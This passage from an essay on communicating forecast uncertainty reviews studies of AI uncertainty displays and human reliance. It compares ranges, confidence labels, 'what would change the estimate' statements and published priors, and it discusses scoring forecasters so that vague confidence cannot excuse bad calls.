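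Most other recent studies show participants a single measure of uncertainty. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), novices judged fifteen skin images for signs of cancer with help from an AI system that presented its uncertainty in different forms. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reviews this line of work and reports that a frequency format, such as "3 out of 10", improved people's reliance on the system. Age and familiarity with statistics also affected the quality of the joint decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied whether the uncertainty applied to single words, reasoning steps or a whole answer, so it studied the location of the uncertainty and not its source.

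Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which it didn't, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The paper also reviews work in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers, right or wrong, so the people were no more accurate. Knowing that the model is unsure helps only if the reader can do something about it, such as order a side view or ask a specialist.

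### Four formats

A forecaster can express how firm a 50% probability is in several ways. The table shows four of them for the three beliefs about one scan.

| Format | Belief A | Belief B | Belief C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range with a 90% chance of containing p | 50% to 50% | 0% to 100% | 5% to 95% |
| Confidence label | High | Low | Low |
| Effect of one more doctor's verdict | Stays at 50% | Moves to 0% or 100% | Moves to 33% or 67% |
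| Published prior | All weight on 50% | Half on 0%, half on 100% | Uniform |

A range is compact, but it hardly separates B from C, and readers can easily misuse it. Novices misinterpret widely used displays of uncertainty in hurricane forecasts, according to *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. In earlier versions of the wind task, people switched off more readily when the chart showed a 95% band than when it showed a 50% band. They may have followed the rule of switching off whenever the band crossed the danger line. With a 50% band, there is a 25% chance of an outcome above the upper edge, so the rule means switching off when the risk exceeds 25%, close to the best threshold of 35%. With a 95% band, it means switching off at 2.5%, which is far too cautious.

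Forecasters should choose the range with the decision in mind and always print the probability next to it. It also helps to state what the range covers, because "40% to 60%" could be the forecaster's belief about p, the spread of several experts' estimates, or the definition of a phrase such as "about as likely as not".

A confidence label takes even less space, and people do respond to it, but they have to guess what it means. In Fygenson and colleagues' second experiment, with 314 people, the effect of the "medium" label didn't consistently fall between those of "low" and "high". Blurred, transparent or coloured icons had no stronger effect overall than plain text. Participants also associated the coloured icons with danger, which makes them a poor fit for a label about evidence, since a forecast can be very uncertain without being alarming.

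Stating what would change the estimate distinguishes all three beliefs without technical terms. It also helps the reader decide whether to wait. The War College officials, who had no special instructions, responded to such a statement as expected. But forecasters can mention only evidence they have thought of. They should also say how much the estimate would change, because "a side view could alter this assessment" fits B, C and many beliefs in between.

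Publishing the prior is the most informative format and the most demanding. Suppose a clinic reports a 50% chance of a fracture after a positive test. It adds that it started from a prior of 10%, and that a positive result is nine times as common in patients with a fracture as in those without. A doctor at another clinic, where only 1% of such patients have fractures, can substitute that prior and get 8%. Someone who began at even odds would get 90%, so the clinic's 50% depends heavily on its prior. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring the reliability of evidence this way, by comparing a belief with what it would have been from a flat prior.

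Stating the prior works when readers can understand it and redo the calculation. They can do neither with a prior over the millions of weights in a neural network, though the network's developer could still publish results under several priors. It is also unclear how ordinary readers would use a prior, or whether they would swap it for one that gives the answer they want. That risk is smaller if the clinic publishes the strength of the evidence separately, because critics can then see which assumption somebody changed.

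### Holding forecasters to their stated doubts

Vague statements of confidence can protect a forecaster from criticism. "We have moderate confidence that the treatment will work" can't be scored with a Brier score, and whoever wrote it can claim afterwards to have been cautious. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that people often defend vague probabilities on the grounds that precise ones could bias analysts or decision-makers, but that researchers have rarely tested this claim. Vague statements are also little use to studies such as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which assesses overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials and needs probabilities it can compare with outcomes.

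To prevent forecasters from using a confidence label to excuse a bad forecast, they should be required to give a probability every time and be scored on it regardless of the label. If two forecasters say 70% and the event doesn't happen, both have a Brier score of 0.49, even if one of them added "low confidence". ODNI's standards partly meet this goal. They ask analysts to write clearly enough for others to assess their accuracy, and they attach numbers to the terms for likelihood but not to confidence levels.

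The spread itself is harder to check. If several people can label the same case, their agreement provides a test. Otherwise, the forecaster's own revisions can help, because a belief about p implies how far the estimate should move, on average, as evidence arrives. After one more doctor's verdict, the expected squared change is 0 under A, 0.25 under B and about 0.03 under C. After unlimited verdicts, it equals the variance of the belief. To test whether its analysts' confidence labels are informative, a hospital could compare a hundred estimates marked "high confidence" with a hundred marked "low confidence". If the labels are informative, the first group should move less as similar amounts of evidence come in.

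An analyst who knows about this test might refuse to revise a "high confidence" estimate. But if the hospital also scores the revised probabilities against the outcomes, stubbornness will raise the analyst's average loss.

Some forecasts will never be checked this way, such as Friedman and Zeckhauser's example of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Nobody can repeat the event, and further study is unlikely to change an analyst's view much in the time available. The spread that an analyst reports for it describes the analyst's own belief. Readers can still ask what the belief rests on, and if the analyst has published a prior and the evidence, they can dispute either one.
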